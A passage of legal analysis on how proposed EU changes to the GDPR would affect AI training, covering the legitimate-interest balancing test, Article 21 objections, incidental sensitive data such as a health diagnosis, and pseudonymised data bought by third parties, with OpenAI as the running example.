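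noyb and Cornelißen disagree about the balancing test. noyb believes the article would presume the outcome in the company's favour, while Cornelißen reads it as keeping the test. Even if Cornelißen is right, a company could cite the article as a sign that lawmakers regard AI training as a legitimate aim, which would make an individual objection harder to win. noyb undersells one safeguard, however. At present people cannot use Article 21 against processing based on a contract, so extending it to all AI processing would give them something new. Its claim that Germany supported the change also needs qualifying. Germany voted against the package, together with Austria and Estonia, though its reported objections were about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

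**Sensitive data.** Under the Council's text, information about subjects such as health could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found such information would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. If the runner's diagnosis had entered a training set and deleting it were technically impossible, OpenAI could lawfully refuse to do so, but it would have to filter the diagnosis and show that the filter worked.

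**Pseudonymised data.** The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, but added a rule that data with the identifying details removed are not personal data for a third party that cannot work out who the people are. A company that bought chats in this form to train its own model could therefore refuse an access request by arguing that the GDPR does not apply to it. The contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI could not use this argument if they act only on OpenAI's instructions, because the rule does not exempt processors.
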